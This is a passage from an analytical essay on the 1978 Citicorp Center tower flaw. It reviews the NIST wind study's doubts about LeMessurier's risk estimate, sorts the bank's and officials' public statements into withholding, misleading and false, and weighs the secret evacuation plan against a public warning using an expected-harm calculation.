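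Duthinh supports his case with the current American standard, which requires engineers to consider wind loads on both axes together, at 75 percent of the values used for each axis alone. This implies that adding two full loads is excessive. In Citicorp's worst braces, however, two 75 percent loads add up to 150 percent of the load from a face wind, more than LeMessurier's 140 percent. In Vardaro's worked example, with three quarters of the weight subtracted, a 50 percent increase in the wind's pull would require eighteen bolts. A detailed analysis can improve on such a simple rule, so this does not prove LeMessurier right, but an engineer who applied today's rule to the tower by hand would also have been alarmed.

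### Were the bolts strong enough?

The main conclusion in Duthinh's blog post is that if the designers had made the tower safe for head-on winds, it would also have been safe for quartering winds, whether its braces were bolted or welded, and the strengthening would have been unnecessary. The study supports the comparison between the two winds but does not test whether the tower was safe in either.

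Park and colleagues did not have a complete set of blueprints, so they sized the steel members themselves, adjusting them until they were adequate. The figure of 72 to 82 percent therefore applies to their own design. It covers the braces but not the joints, which LeMessurier was worried about.

The published study's method of combining loads also suits braces better than bolts. The total was 1.2 times the building's own weight, plus the weight of its contents and occupants, plus the wind load. This tests whether wind and weight together might crush a brace. The bolts, however, were in danger when the wind pulled a joint apart and the weight offset too little of the pull. Engineers check for this separately, counting only part of the building's own weight. Such a check would probably not have made corner winds the worse case, because a face wind that pulls harder before the weight is subtracted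 also pulls harder afterwards. But it would have shown how close the joints were to failing, which cannot be determined from the published study.

There is good reason to think they were too close. The New York office's second mistake, subtracting all of the weight instead of three quarters, was unrelated to corner winds. In Vardaro's example, it left the joint with four bolts when the steel specification required eight for a face wind alone. If bolts break at twice their rated load, four would fail in a face wind about 10 percent faster than the design wind, while eight would hold until the wind was 26 percent faster. The numbers are only illustrative, but by this standard the tower was not safely designed for head-on winds, and Duthinh's condition was not met.

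The study's results may even mean that the danger came from face winds rather than corner winds. If the designers sized the bolts from their separate north-south and east-west analyses, they left out the sideways rocking in a face wind, just as they left out the second component of a corner wind. In the NIST model, the most heavily loaded braces carry 8.7 in a face wind, while the largest moment on a single axis is 6.0. That is a 45 percent increase, slightly more than the increase that prompted LeMessurier's trip to Canada. Park and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it depends on an isolated model and on what loads the designers used.

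Close collaborators of LeMessurier said the tower had more defects than Morgenstern's article revealed, according to Duthinh, who calls the doubled stresses the major "but not the only" reason for the repair. The letter from Robertson's office to Engineering News-Record, which Kremer cites, also suggested other faults. These claims come without details, so they are weak evidence. Still, Robertson had led a re-examination of the whole frame, including its sensitivity to quartering winds, and he had no reason to protect LeMessurier's theory. Nothing suggests that he thought the welding was unnecessary.

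### No reply, and a file at Harvard

The NIST engineers asked for a re-examination of the case, especially the basis for the decision to strengthen the tower. The journal that published *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* accepted replies until August 6, 2019, and its page for the study lists none. The lack of replies may mean that specialists agreed, or that nobody with the right data wanted to spend months studying an old building.

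Greenburg's 2025 book could have answered some of these questions, since he found LeMessurier's Project SERENE file at Harvard. But he told ENR that he tried to focus on "human interest rather than engineering details". The reviewer says his research gives new insight into LeMessurier's turmoil and motives. Marani regrets that the book has no technical drawings, only a simple diagram of the two wind directions. The reviewer for ASCE repeats LeMessurier's odds and treats the danger as real. None of the three reviewers mentions the NIST study.

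The material needed to test properly whether the danger was real now seems to exist. The file at Harvard describes the faults as LeMessurier understood them, and Duthinh has seen data from the original wind tunnel tests. An engineer with the file, the data and the drawings of the joints could calculate the loads the real bolts would have carried in winds from every direction.

On present evidence, corner winds were probably less dangerous than LeMessurier believed, and his figure of one in sixteen deserves little trust. The claim that the tower needed no repair is weaker, because it holds only if the joints were safe in a face wind, and the error in the number of bolts suggests they were not. The true risk may have been well below one in sixteen, but it could also have been higher if Robertson's office was right or face winds were the real threat.

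### The cost of being wrong

It would be unfair to judge the decisions of 1978 by calculations nobody could do then. LeMessurier took his concern to the best wind laboratory he knew, and its results were worse than his own. Robertson, who was no friend of his, took the problem at least as seriously. They were right to act, even if a future study shows that the tower would have stood. By the same reasoning, the NIST study cannot excuse the secrecy, because the people who kept the secret believed that thousands of lives were at risk.

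They could have known, however, that the evidence was uncertain. One man, under great strain, had arrived at the figure of one in sixteen in a few days by interpreting data from tests made for another purpose. A reasonable person might have put the chance that he was badly wrong at one in ten, or one in three. That sort of doubt affects the case for a warning much more than the case for a repair.

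The repair was cheap compared with the tower, which had cost $175 million. LeMessurier said Citicorp put the cost of the repair at $4.3 million, while Nusbaum, the construction manager, recalled that his firm spent $8 million on the structural work alone. Suppose the bank had thought there was only one chance in ten that LeMessurier was right. If he was right, the one-in-sixteen annual risk meant a 48 percent chance of collapse over the next ten years, and a tenth of that is 4.8 percent. Even without counting deaths, the expected loss would have been about $8.3 million, which is more than either figure for the repair.

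The repair's value did not depend on the diagnosis being exactly right. Steel plates welded over the joints make them stronger against wind from any direction. If LeMessurier was wrong about corner winds but the bolts were too few for face winds, the plates still fixed the real fault. If nothing was wrong, the bank and LeMessurier's insurer lost some money, but the bank got a stronger building.

A warning would have done less good than the repair, because it could protect people only until the welders finished, while the repair reduced the risk for as long as the tower stood. On LeMessurier's figures, the interim risk without the damper was about 1 percent. If there was a one-in-ten chance that those figures were right, the risk falls to about one in a thousand. That is still serious for a full office tower, but it leaves a much smaller benefit to weigh against the harm a mistake could do.

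A needless warning would also have harmed different people. Tenants might have moved out, nearby shops might have lost customers, and families might have spent weeks afraid of a building that was sound. None of them had designed the tower, and a later correction would not have undone the harm. A false alarm might also have made people slower to believe the next warning. The bank could therefore have doubted the danger enough to hesitate over a warning and still have had good reason to start welding.

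Doubt about the danger did not necessarily justify silence. The harm from a mistaken warning depends on what people are told to do. Emptying the neighborhood would have been very expensive. It would have cost far less to announce that engineers had doubts about some joints, were strengthening them and would close the tower in a severe storm, and the announcement could have explained the uncertainty. Publicity would also have let outside engineers look for mistakes, a check that secrecy delayed for decades.

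The bank could have had the evidence checked without going public, by paying engineers with no stake in the tower to recalculate the wind forces and the strength of the bolts. The welders would not have had to wait for the results, because the repair made sense even if LeMessurier was probably wrong. Robertson's review covered part of this, but he was advising the bank, and his conclusions about the corner winds remained private. If independent engineers had confirmed the danger in August, the bank would have had a stronger reason to warn people while a warning could still help them.

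## Who was told, and what the public heard instead

By the morning of August 8, 1978, when Citibank issued its press release, at least twenty people knew that the tower might fall. LeMessurier or the bank had told nearly all of them because they could help with the repair, for example by providing wind data, legal advice, money, steel or a plan for a storm. The people who worked in the tower or lived near it could not help in these ways and were not told, and the next day's newspapers reported that the building was in no danger.

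### The order of disclosure

The table follows Morgenstern, and Vardaro gives nearly the same dates.

| Date | Who learned of the flaw | How |
|---|---|---|
| July 26 | Alan Davenport and his deputy, the wind experts | LeMessurier asked them to check his calculations against their data |
| By July 28 | A trusted colleague in Cambridge; LeMessurier's wife, Dorothy | LeMessurier talked to the colleague and telephoned his wife |
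| July 31 | Carl Sapers, the architect's lawyer; Northbrook, the liability insurer | Lunch with Sapers, then a telephone call |
| August 1 | Northbrook's lawyers; Leslie Robertson; in the evening, the architect Hugh Stubbins | Meetings in New York, then a visit to Stubbins's house |
| August 2 | John Reed, then Walter Wriston | Meetings at the bank and at LeMessurier's office |
| August 3 | Henry DeFord and Robert Dexter of Citicorp; two engineers from the steel contractor, Karl Koch Erecting | A planning meeting in the tower |
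| August 7 | Arthur Nusbaum of HRH Construction; in the evening, Mike Reilly of the Red Cross | Nusbaum received the repair drawings; DeFord, Dexter and Robertson met Reilly |
| August 8, afternoon | The acting building commissioner and nine other senior city officials | LeMessurier briefed them at Robertson's office |
| After August 7 | The police and the mayor's Office of Emergency Management | Planning sessions with the Red Cross |

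Lawyers and an insurer heard about the danger before the building's owner did. Sapers advised LeMessurier not to tell Citicorp until he had consulted his insurer, and someone at Northbrook warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone except its attorneys. This probably caused little delay, because Stubbins, the only one of them who had dealt with Wriston, was away until the evening of August 1.

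City officials learned of the flaw after the owner did, and after the public had received a false account. Citibank put out its press release on the morning of August 8, and LeMessurier met the officials that afternoon. He spoke for more than an hour about diagonal winds, his own office's failure to notice and report the danger, and the planned repair. The officials praised his courage and candor.

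The bank's press release probably came before the city briefing. Morgenstern and Vardaro both give that order, and Morgenstern gives a day and a time of day for each event. Karagianis and the Online Ethics Center put the briefing first, but their accounts are short summaries that date neither event. If city officials had been briefed first, they could have asked for an accurate statement before approving the work. Instead, they had to choose between supporting what the bank had already announced and contradicting it.

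It is less clear how much people on the edge of the project knew. The damper's manufacturer, MTS Systems, sent a technician to watch over the machine, and its list of supplies included a radio with a weather band, so the company evidently understood that storms mattered. Wriston called the president of AT&T to get lines installed overnight for the instruments that monitored the steel, but Morgenstern does not report what reason he gave. According to some accounts, Mayor Ed Koch and the head of the welders' union also knew. The welders worked nights inside the tower, and none of the main accounts makes clear what anyone told them about the risk.

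### The people nobody told

99% Invisible points out that nobody told the tower's office workers about the flaw. The program's reporter, Joel Werner, whose wife worked in a Midtown skyscraper, says he would want her to decide for herself whether to go to work in a faulty building. According to Morgenstern, LeMessurier gave Citicorp some new wind figures as the possible basis of a cover story about the repairs, which he intended for tenants as well as the press.

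The secrecy extended well beyond the tower. According to Kremer, other property owners and tens of thousands of residents, shop workers and office workers were to hear of the danger only if a hurricane was approaching.

St. Peter's Lutheran Church stood directly beneath one of the tower's corners, so it had a stronger claim to be told than most neighbors. Marani notes that the congregation had no part in the talks about the repair or the disaster planning, and that Greenburg's book does not establish whether the congregation resented being left out.

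Other engineers heard nothing either, apart from the few who worked on the problem. Diane Hartley, the Princeton student, also heard nothing and still assumed her own figures were wrong.

### Withholding, misleading and lying

The people involved in the secrecy did three different things, which critics and defenders often discuss as a single act. To see the difference, suppose a man is selling a car he knows has failing brakes.

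- He withholds a fact if he does not mention the brakes.
- He misleads with a true fact if he says that a mechanic looked at the brakes last week. A mechanic did, but the seller wants the buyer to conclude that the brakes are sound.
- He states a falsehood if he says that the brakes are fine. Because he knows this is untrue, it is also a lie.

The NIST study raised the possibility that the tower was never in serious danger from corner winds. If so, "no danger" happened to be true, but the people who said it had good reason to think it was false. Because lying depends on what the speaker believes, the table classifies each statement by what the speaker had learned by August 1978.

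| Statement | Who made it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have recommended more welding on the wind bracing | Citibank, in its release | True, but withholds the reason |
| The engineers "have assured us that there is no danger" | Citibank, in its release | Falsehood |
| "We wear both belts and suspenders here" | DeFord, to the Daily News | Misleading |
| The building could already withstand a hundred-year wind | DeFord, to the Daily News | Falsehood |
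| There are new data on wind | DeFord, in interviews | True, but misleading |
| The new data are the reason for the welding | DeFord and the building commissioner | Falsehood |
| Winds of up to 150 miles an hour could break the bolts | The building commissioner, to the Daily News | Misleading |
| The tower has well over the support it needs | LeMessurier, to Engineering News-Record | Falsehood |
| No answer on whether the extra bracing is necessary | LeMessurier, to Engineering News-Record | Withholding |

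#### "No danger"

Citibank had six days to prepare its press release. Wriston said on August 2 that he would have to start drafting one and took notes on a yellow pad, and the bank published three paragraphs on August 8. Most of what Morgenstern quotes from it is accurate, since the building's designers had recommended more welding.

At best, "no danger" was true only in ordinary weather. LeMessurier thought people could safely use the tower in all but the most violent weather, as long as the damper was running, and he could honestly have told the bank so. But a tower that was unsafe in a violent storm was still dangerous, and the bank knew this exception mattered. Robertson had told DeFord and Dexter on August 4 that they needed a plan to evacuate the tower and a large area around it.

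DeFord himself repeated the assurance in a Wall Street Journal story published on August 9, which Kremer quotes. He said that engineers had assured the bank the building "isn't in any danger", and that the work was meant "to anticipate the impossible that might happen". Two days earlier, on the evening of August 7, he had met with the Red Cross to plan for the tower's collapse.

#### Belts and suspenders

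The welds corrected the only bracing the tower had, but DeFord's belt-and-suspenders remark to the Daily News suggested that they were an extra precaution on bracing that was already sound. Since he was using a figure of speech, it is fairer to call the remark misleading than false.

DeFord's claim that the building could withstand a hundred-year wind was more specific, and it contradicted the engineers' figures. Such a wind has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, while LeMessurier had put the annual risk of collapse at 1.8 percent with the damper running and 6.25 percent without it. DeFord understated the risk by a factor of nearly two with the damper and more than six without it. He may have been repeating the strength the designers originally intended, but he said the building could withstand such a wind "as it is", meaning in its current condition.

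In the same interview, DeFord explained why the bank had announced the work: "We don't want people concerned." That seems to have been an honest account of the bank's motive.

#### The new wind data

The cover story started from a fact. During LeMessurier's visit to Canada, one of Davenport's assistants mentioned that strong winds might be slightly more likely than the laboratory had predicted in 1973. LeMessurier first took this as more bad news and only later realized it could be useful.

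The new figures did make the tower's position slightly worse. If, for example, they raised the expected wind speed by 2 percent, the wind's force would rise by about 4 percent, and the load on the bolts in the simplified joint described earlier would rise from 25 units to 29. By LeMessurier's calculation, a diagonal wind would raise that load to 65. The new figures gave the bank another reason to strengthen the joints, but they could not explain an emergency.

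It was therefore misleading to say that there were new data. DeFord went further and told reporters that the bank had decided on the welds as soon as it learned of the data. That was false, because the bank had agreed to the repair after LeMessurier told Reed and Wriston about the flaw.

Accounts differ on where this explanation first appeared. Karagianis and the Online Ethics Center place it in the press release, but Morgenstern, who quotes from the release, attributes it to DeFord's interviews. The Online Ethics Center also calls the explanation true "to some extent", on the grounds that winds that year were likely to be stronger than normal. That misunderstands the data, which were a revised estimate of how often strong winds occur, not a forecast for 1978.

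#### The building commissioner

Reporters had noticed the crowd of officials at Robertson's office and were calling to ask about it. After the briefing, the acting building commissioner, who was responsible for the safety of the city's buildings, returned their calls and lied. He said the work was only a prudent response to new weather data, though he had just heard the real reason.

Kremer and Vardaro both identify the acting commissioner as Blaise Parascandola, drawing on the Daily News of August 9. Some other accounts name Irving E. Minkin, and Morgenstern gives no name. The newspaper is better evidence than later retellings because its reporter was writing at the time.

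Parascandola told the News that there was always a chance of winds of up to 150 miles an hour, which could break the bolts. A wind that strong very probably would have broken them, but a much weaker one might have too. Kremer points out that the highest wind speed ever recorded in Manhattan was 113 miles an hour, so readers would have thought the danger remote. Still, unlike the bank, Parascandola gave careful readers a hint that the bolts were the weak point.

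#### LeMessurier and the engineering press

In an interview reported on August 17 by Engineering News-Record, the main trade magazine for construction, LeMessurier maintained that the tower had "well over the structural support it requires". That was a lie, unless the magazine misreported him. He also withheld information by declining to say whether the extra bracing was necessary. He then said, "I advised the bank and they listened to me", which was true but misleading, because in an article about a precaution it made him sound like a careful consultant instead of the man whose firm had made the mistake.

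His readers were fellow engineers, the people best placed to question the explanation or learn from the real one. He helped hide the nature of the repairs from the magazine as well as the public, according to a review of Greenburg's book in ENR, as the magazine is now called.

LeMessurier later admitted that he had not been truthful. In a 1995 talk at MIT he said they had had to "cook up a line of bull", and that white lies were "entirely moral" in the circumstances because the truth would have spread terror. That same year he gave Engineering News-Record an explanation that concerned his own position rather than the public's fear, saying that he had told a few white lies to avoid revealing all his concerns and adding, "I wasn't ready yet."

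Vardaro describes an argument that LeMessurier's statements were "close enough" to the truth under the circumstances. This works reasonably well for "I advised the bank", which was accurate but left out a great deal, but not for the claim that the tower had more support than it needed, because LeMessurier's own calculations had shown the opposite. Vardaro also suggests that an engineer's duty to a client might have overridden any obligation to say more. Even if it did, an engineer can keep a client's confidence by staying quiet, without saying anything false.

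Most of the others who knew said nothing in public. Kremer criticizes the architects, engineers, lawyers, contractors and officials who let the false statements stand. They did not lie, but their silence did more harm than it would have if the bank had also kept quiet, because the public had a false assurance that any of them could have corrected.

### The newspaper strike

On Wednesday, August 9, LeMessurier returned to his hotel at about five in the afternoon. His wife told him that a reporter from *The New York Times* had been trying to reach him for hours. He telephoned Sapers, who advised him to talk to the paper and do the best he could. At two minutes past six he called the *Times* and heard a recording, because a strike had shut the paper down.

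Vardaro's account reads as if the strike began on August 8, the day of the press release, but newspaper reports support Morgenstern's date. *Strike shuts N.Y. papers* (1978), an Associated Press story in the Michigan Daily of Thursday, August 10, reports that the pressmen's union walked out at the *Times*, the *Daily News* and the *New York Post* the previous night. The three papers announced that they would print no Thursday editions. Some histories date the strike from August 10, the first day without papers, while *‘N.Y. Times’ staff in strike*, a wire story from that November, dates the shutdown from August 9.

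According to 99% Invisible, LeMessurier told his MIT audience that all New York newspapers were on strike until October. The *Post* did return on October 5, but the *Times* and *Daily News* did not resume until November 6, after the welders had finished.

The *Daily News* and the *Wall Street Journal* both carried the bank's story on August 9, and neither questioned the new wind data. The strike then prevented a second round of reporting by the city's largest newsrooms. With another week, a reporter could have asked the laboratory in Ontario what the data were, or asked why a precaution required a meeting with ten city officials.

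LeMessurier's term "press blackout" overstates the effect of the newspaper strike. The pressmen had not struck the *Wall Street Journal*, and Engineering News-Record published its article while the three dailies were closed. Several temporary newspapers appeared, and *The News World*, a small daily that kept printing, reached a circulation of 400,000. Reporters from the closed papers wrote for some of these papers, but none of them seems to have uncovered the story, and Morgenstern found no further articles about it after the strike.

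The *Times* might therefore not have exposed the flaw. LeMessurier kept to the cover story when he spoke to Engineering News-Record, and he might well have done the same with the *Times*. But the reporter would have had other possible sources, because the group that knew was growing to include Red Cross staff, police and city officials, and the welding went on for about two months. LeMessurier called the newspaper blackout "the greatest thing that ever happened", and it did make the secret much easier to keep.

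The bank could not have counted on the newspaper strike. The publishers had announced two weeks earlier that they would impose new terms if they had no contract, but nobody could have known when a strike would start or how long it would last. If the *Times* had exposed the flaw in August, New Yorkers would have learned at the same time that they were in danger and that the bank and the city had lied about it. The same officials might then have had to persuade them to leave their homes ahead of a storm.

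### Did the repair need a falsehood?

The bank had to give some explanation for the repairs, or tenants and reporters would have come up with their own. Tenants could see the plywood enclosures that carpenters had built inside the offices, partly to hide the work, and the welding was visible from a distance. It looked like a pillar of fire to LeMessurier when he saw it from across the East River, flying back to New York one Sunday night.

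Karl Koch Erecting and city officials cooperated in the repair because they knew what was wrong, so the repair did not depend on the false explanation. Karl Koch Erecting provided the steel after its engineers had seen the joints. After LeMessurier told city officials everything, they offered to have a trusted inspector test and certify welders at once.

Citibank could have issued the same release without the assurance. The bank would still have announced that the building's engineers had recommended stronger connections in the wind bracing, and it could have added when the welders would work and when they expected to finish. It would have withheld the reason for the work without saying anything false.

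If a reporter had asked whether the building was safe, a refusal to answer would have suggested that something was wrong, because the owner of a sound building would simply say yes. The bank could honestly have said that it would not discuss the engineers' findings until the work was complete, but the *Times* would probably then have gone to LeMessurier a day earlier.

The bank could have told the public more without revealing the design error, the odds of collapse or the size of the area at risk. It could have said that LeMessurier considered the tower safe in normal weather (Robertson was less confident), that the new welds were needed for severe storms, and that forecasters were on watch so that the bank could close the building if one approached. This would have told office workers what they most needed to know, which was to stay away from the tower in a storm.

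It would also have been a mild public warning. Reporters would have asked how severe a storm the building could withstand, and the bank would have found it hard to avoid saying more. Tenants might have left or sued, and LeMessurier's reputation would have been in question during the repair. Whether people would also have panicked is a separate matter. The false statements protected the bank and LeMessurier from these consequences and kept the repair quiet once people began to ask about it, but they did not make the steel stronger or the work faster.

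## The evacuation plan and the risk while repairs went on

People did not know about the danger, so the engineers and the bank had to protect them. LeMessurier and Robertson met Wriston and within a week had helped to arrange night welding, backup power for the damper, instruments on the steel, private weather forecasts and a plan to evacuate part of Midtown. Most of these measures made a collapse less likely or would give earlier warning of one, but only the evacuation plan could save people if a storm strong enough to bring down the tower arrived.

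### Welding by night

The welders had to weld steel plates, two inches thick and six feet long, over more than 200 bolted joints. Citicorp wanted them to work around the clock, but according to Morgenstern, construction manager Arthur Nusbaum refused to allow welding during office hours because he feared that the smoke would panic the tenants and set off every smoke detector in the building. Seven days a week, carpenters and drywall crews opened the walls between five and eight in the evening, welders worked until four in the morning with the fire alarms switched off, and laborers cleaned up before the first secretaries arrived.

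This timetable gave the welders eight hours a day. In an empty tower, enough welders working three shifts could have finished the worst joints in about a third of the time. Keeping the offices open therefore prolonged the interim risk, but by how much is unclear because Nusbaum was already worried about a shortage of certified welders. Switching off the alarms also created a fire risk, though at hours when few people were inside.

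LeMessurier partly made up for the short shifts by starting with the weakest joints, which reduced the risk fastest in the first weeks.

### Watching the steel and the weather

Backup generators and a resident technician kept the damper ready. A California firm attached strain gauges to some of the steel members to see how the frame was responding to the wind. The gauges were strips of tape containing zigzag wires that gave an electrical signal as the steel stretched. Telephone lines carried the signals to a command center in Robertson's office at 230 Park Avenue, eight blocks from the tower.

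One night the readings went off the chart and then stopped. The people in the office were more baffled than afraid, because the weather was calm. The firm had not hired union electricians, and someone had gone up and cut the wires. During a storm, the loss of readings would have been harder to dismiss.

In a severe storm, the load on the bolts would have risen so steeply that an engineer watching the gauges would have had little time to act, perhaps a few minutes.

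Longer notice had to come from forecasters. Robertson assembled an advisory group from universities and Brookhaven National Laboratory and hired two independent forecasters to predict the wind four times a day. 99% Invisible mentions three weather services on duty around the clock.

### How large an area, and how many people

The bank, the Red Cross and other agencies met about half a dozen times and agreed that in a wind alert the police and the mayor's emergency staff would clear the tower and the surrounding neighborhood. The Red Cross would provide food and temporary shelter, using 1,200 to 2,000 workers according to Morgenstern, or 2,500 volunteers according to 99% Invisible.

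Published accounts disagree about the size of the area and, more seriously, about the number of people who might have died. The figure of 200,000 appears in several, with different meanings. Engineers Ireland's *Citicorp Center tower how failure was averted*, for example, gives it as the number of people at risk.

| Figure | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-block radius | Area to evacuate | Vardaro; 99% Invisible; LeMessurier, in Karagianis |
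| 156 city blocks | Area to evacuate | Kremer, from a 1996 BBC and A&E film |
| Up to 200,000 | Deaths | Vardaro, and a BBC web page quoted by Kremer; both credit the Red Cross |
| 200,000 | People to evacuate | Vardaro, later in the same study |
| Up to 200,000 | People at risk | Engineers Ireland |
| Tens of thousands | Deaths | A television documentary, in 99% Invisible |
| Thousands | Deaths | LeMessurier at MIT, in Vardaro |

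The two descriptions of the area, a ten-block radius and 156 blocks, probably refer to the same plan. Twenty street blocks in Manhattan make a mile, so a ten-block radius is half a mile, which gives a circle of about 22 million square feet. Divided into 156 blocks, that is an average of 140,000 square feet each, or about 264 feet by 530 including the streets, a reasonable size for a block in that part of Midtown. A half-mile radius also means that Robertson's command center was inside the area the police would have had to clear.

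A daytime population of 200,000 would be about 1,300 people per block, which is believable for an office district. But 200,000 deaths would mean that nearly everyone in the area died. If the 915-foot tower had fallen on its side, it would have reached about three and a half blocks. A circle of that radius covers only an eighth of the evacuation zone, and the tower would have hit only part of that circle because it could have fallen in only one direction.

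A much higher death toll would require a chain reaction of collapsing buildings. 99% Invisible describes skyscrapers falling like dominoes from Midtown to Central Park, but none of the main accounts gives an engineering calculation to support this. The Red Cross figure was most likely the number of people to evacuate, which later accounts turned into a number of deaths. LeMessurier's estimate of "thousands" of deaths is easier to defend.

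### A delayed warning

The planners had arranged for the police to warn people of the danger only if forecasters predicted dangerous wind. A delayed warning like this can protect people about as well as an early one, but only if forecasters see the storm coming early enough for the police to empty the area and the people in charge give the order in time. The public also has to move at once, without having heard of the plan before.

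Hurricane Ella came closest to testing the plan. It formed on August 30 and by September 1 had winds of 125 miles an hour. Forecasters were tracking it by satellite, ship and aircraft, so they would not have missed its approach.

The warning time depended on how fast the storm moved. Cape Hatteras is about 400 miles from New York. A hurricane moving at 15 miles an hour would cover that distance in about 27 hours, while one moving at 50, roughly the speed of the 1938 New England hurricane, would take eight. Dangerous winds would reach the city before the storm's center did.

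No published account gives the time the police expected the evacuation to take. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center offers a rough comparison. According to Fire Engineering's *Have We Learned the Evacuation Lessons?*, tens of thousands of people spent about 100,000 hours looking for information and a way out, which averages two and a half hours each if there were 40,000 of them. They faced smoke, which people leaving before a storm would not, but the police in 1978 would have had 156 blocks to clear. They could probably have done it with a day's notice, but eight hours might have been too short.

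### Who would have given the order

The emergency group met in Robertson's office at 6:30 a.m. on September 1. Vardaro and 99% Invisible say the evacuation was hours away. LeMessurier's recollection, in Morgenstern, is less definite. He recalled that nobody dared to say they would probably "press the panic button".

Morgenstern writes that the storm turned out to sea a few hours later, but weather records suggest that it took longer. *Hurricane Ella near closest point of approach to U.S. mainland*, a satellite image from the US weather agency NOAA, was taken at 6:01 p.m. New York time, and according to its caption the storm turned northeast a few hours after that. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Tropical Cyclone Season Summary for 1978* (2023) reports that Ella drifted slowly north on September 2 and did not accelerate northeast until September 3. On either account, the group could not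 have known by midday on Friday that the danger had passed.

The danger to New York may also have been smaller than LeMessurier remembered. As early as August 31, the National Hurricane Center expected Ella to turn northeast without striking North Carolina. But forecasts at the time were often wrong, and a storm that stalls offshore is hard to predict.

DeFord and Dexter asked LeMessurier that morning how far the repairs had got. He told them the most critical joints were finished and the tower, with its damper running, could withstand a 200-year storm. Three weeks of welding had therefore cut the annual risk by nearly three quarters, from about 1.8 percent to 0.5 percent.

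LeMessurier did not say how severe a storm the tower could survive without the damper, which Robertson refused to count on. If the damper made the same proportional difference as it had before the repair, the frame alone could have survived about a 58-year storm, which is still a risk of 1.7 percent a year. With Ella, a major hurricane, already off the coast, an annual average was not enough to decide what to do. The group needed to know how likely Ella was to bring winds beyond the tower's limit, and none of the published accounts includes that estimate.

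Forecasters in North Carolina faced a similar decision about the same storm. On September 1, the hurricane center issued a hurricane watch for the Outer Banks, where thousands of people were arriving for the Labor Day weekend and only one road led out. Campgrounds reachable only by ferry closed, and business was poor at many hotels. Ella stayed offshore, and the strongest gust along that coast was 31 miles an hour.

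The forecasters could risk that false alarm because they were not hiding anything. In New York, a false alarm would have exposed the flaw and shown that the bank and the city had misled the public. That gave the group a reason to wait for more certainty than a public plan would have required. The group could have told the tower's workers to stay home that Friday, which would have caused little disruption before a long weekend, but no account mentions such an instruction.

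People's ability to follow the evacuation order is the hardest part to judge. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*, a ruling on a hypothetical case much like Citicorp, describes the hypothetical plan as "untested". The real plan was untested too. Residents had no instructions about where to go, employers had not chosen people to check their floors, and newspapers had reported in August that the tower was safe.

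### Storms without notice

Robertson worried more about a tornado than a hurricane, because hurricanes give hours or days of notice. He feared that a tornado larger than the small ones that sometimes touched down in the area would strike the tower. The table compares how the plan would have worked in each kind of storm.

| What the plan needed | Hurricane Ella | Sudden local storm |
|---|---|---|
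| A visible sign | Yes | Perhaps none until the storm formed |
| Enough notice | Probably, unless the storm sped up | Minutes at most |
| A decision in time | Uncertain; Ella turned before anyone gave the order | Almost impossible |
| A public able to move unprepared | Uncertain | No |

Forecasts came four times a day, so a storm could have formed and struck between two of them. The people in the building would then have depended entirely on the repairs and the damper.

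A mild public warning to stay away from the tower in bad weather would have had the same weakness, because it would not have helped someone already at a desk when a tornado formed. Only people who had stopped going into the building would have been safe, either because the bank had closed it or because they had heard about the flaw and stayed away.

### A rule for waiting

We can choose between a delayed warning and an immediate one by comparing their expected harm. Let *p* be the interim risk and *H* the number of people a collapse would kill if nobody tried to move them. The secret plan would save a share *q* of those people, and a public warning would save a share *w*. The warning would also do harm *C*, which includes lost business, fear and any injuries in a panic.

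- Expected harm from waiting: *p* × *H* × (1 − *q*)
- Expected harm from warning: *p* × *H* × (1 − *w*) + *C*

Waiting does less harm than a public warning only if *p* × *H* × (*w* − *q*) is smaller than *C*. Here *p* is the interim risk, *H* is the harm, *w* − *q* is the extra share of that harm that a public warning would avert, and *C* is the harm the warning itself would do.

The value of a public warning depends on how many more people it would have saved than the secret evacuation plan. If the plan would have saved 60 percent of the people and a warning 90 percent, the warning deserves credit only for the extra 30 percentage points. A defender of secrecy can point out that a plan existed, and a critic can reply that thousands of lives were at stake, but neither fact shows how large the difference was.

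The rule assumes that the repair takes equally long with or without a warning. The case for a warning is stronger if it would have shortened the repair by letting the bank empty the tower and weld by day, and weaker if tenants' lawsuits would have delayed the work.

### The rule applied to Citicorp

The calculation below starts with an interim risk of 1 percent, the estimate derived earlier from LeMessurier's figures for the tower without its damper. It assumes that a collapse would kill 5,000 people and that a warning would save an extra 30 percent of them. The death toll and the 30 percent are guesses, so the other rows change one input at a time.

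| Assumption | Interim risk | Deaths in a collapse | Extra share saved | Expected lives saved by a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 5,000 | 30% | 15 |
| The damper works | 0.3% | 5,000 | 30% | 4.5 |
| A collapse kills 20,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 30% | 60 |
| The secret plan works almost as well | 1% | 5,000 | 2% | 1 |
| The secret plan fails badly | 1% | 5,000 | 80% | 40 |
| One chance in ten that LeMessurier is right | 0.1% | 5,000 | 30% | 1.5 |

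US agencies today value preventing one death at about $3 million in 1978 dollars. At that value, saving the 15 lives in the starting case is worth $45 million, about ten times Citicorp's estimate of the repair cost.

The answer depends on what kind of warning the bank might have given. The bank was right not to empty the whole neighborhood for the 29 working days between August 3 and September 13. If each person kept away from work cost $100 a day, the evacuation would have cost about $580 million, far more than the benefit in any row of the table.

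Closing only the tower is a closer decision. If 5,000 people worked there, the closure would have cost about $14.5 million. That is well below the $45 million benefit in the starting case but slightly above the $13.5 million benefit if the damper works. Robertson's doubts about the damper might therefore have justified closing the building, and a faster repair would have strengthened the case.

A truthful announcement, with a public plan to close the tower before a storm, would have cost much less than either. Even if it had cost the bank $10 million in lost tenants and legal claims, it would have passed the test in the starting case. At that cost, it would have failed if the secret plan worked almost as well as the public one, because the warning would then have saved only one expected life, worth $3 million.

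The case for an announcement therefore depends most on the extra share, which varies forty-fold in the table, much more than the interim risk or the death toll. The historical evidence does little to narrow that range. The police might have moved nearly everyone without any preparation in a slow hurricane, but in a fast one thousands of lives might have depended on whether people already knew what to do.

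The same rule indicates when the group should have stopped waiting. On these assumptions, clearing 200,000 people for one day would have cost about $20 million, equivalent to about seven lives. If an evacuation would have saved 4,000 of the 5,000 people, it was worth doing once the chance of collapse reached about one in 600.

That threshold is so low that a group following it might have had to evacuate the neighborhood hundreds of times for every storm that would have brought the tower down. On the morning of September 1, with a major hurricane off the Carolinas, the chance of collapse may well have been above one in 600, yet nobody gave the order. A delayed warning protects people well only if those in charge are willing to raise many false alarms, and the first one would have ended the secrecy.

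### The Boeing 737 MAX

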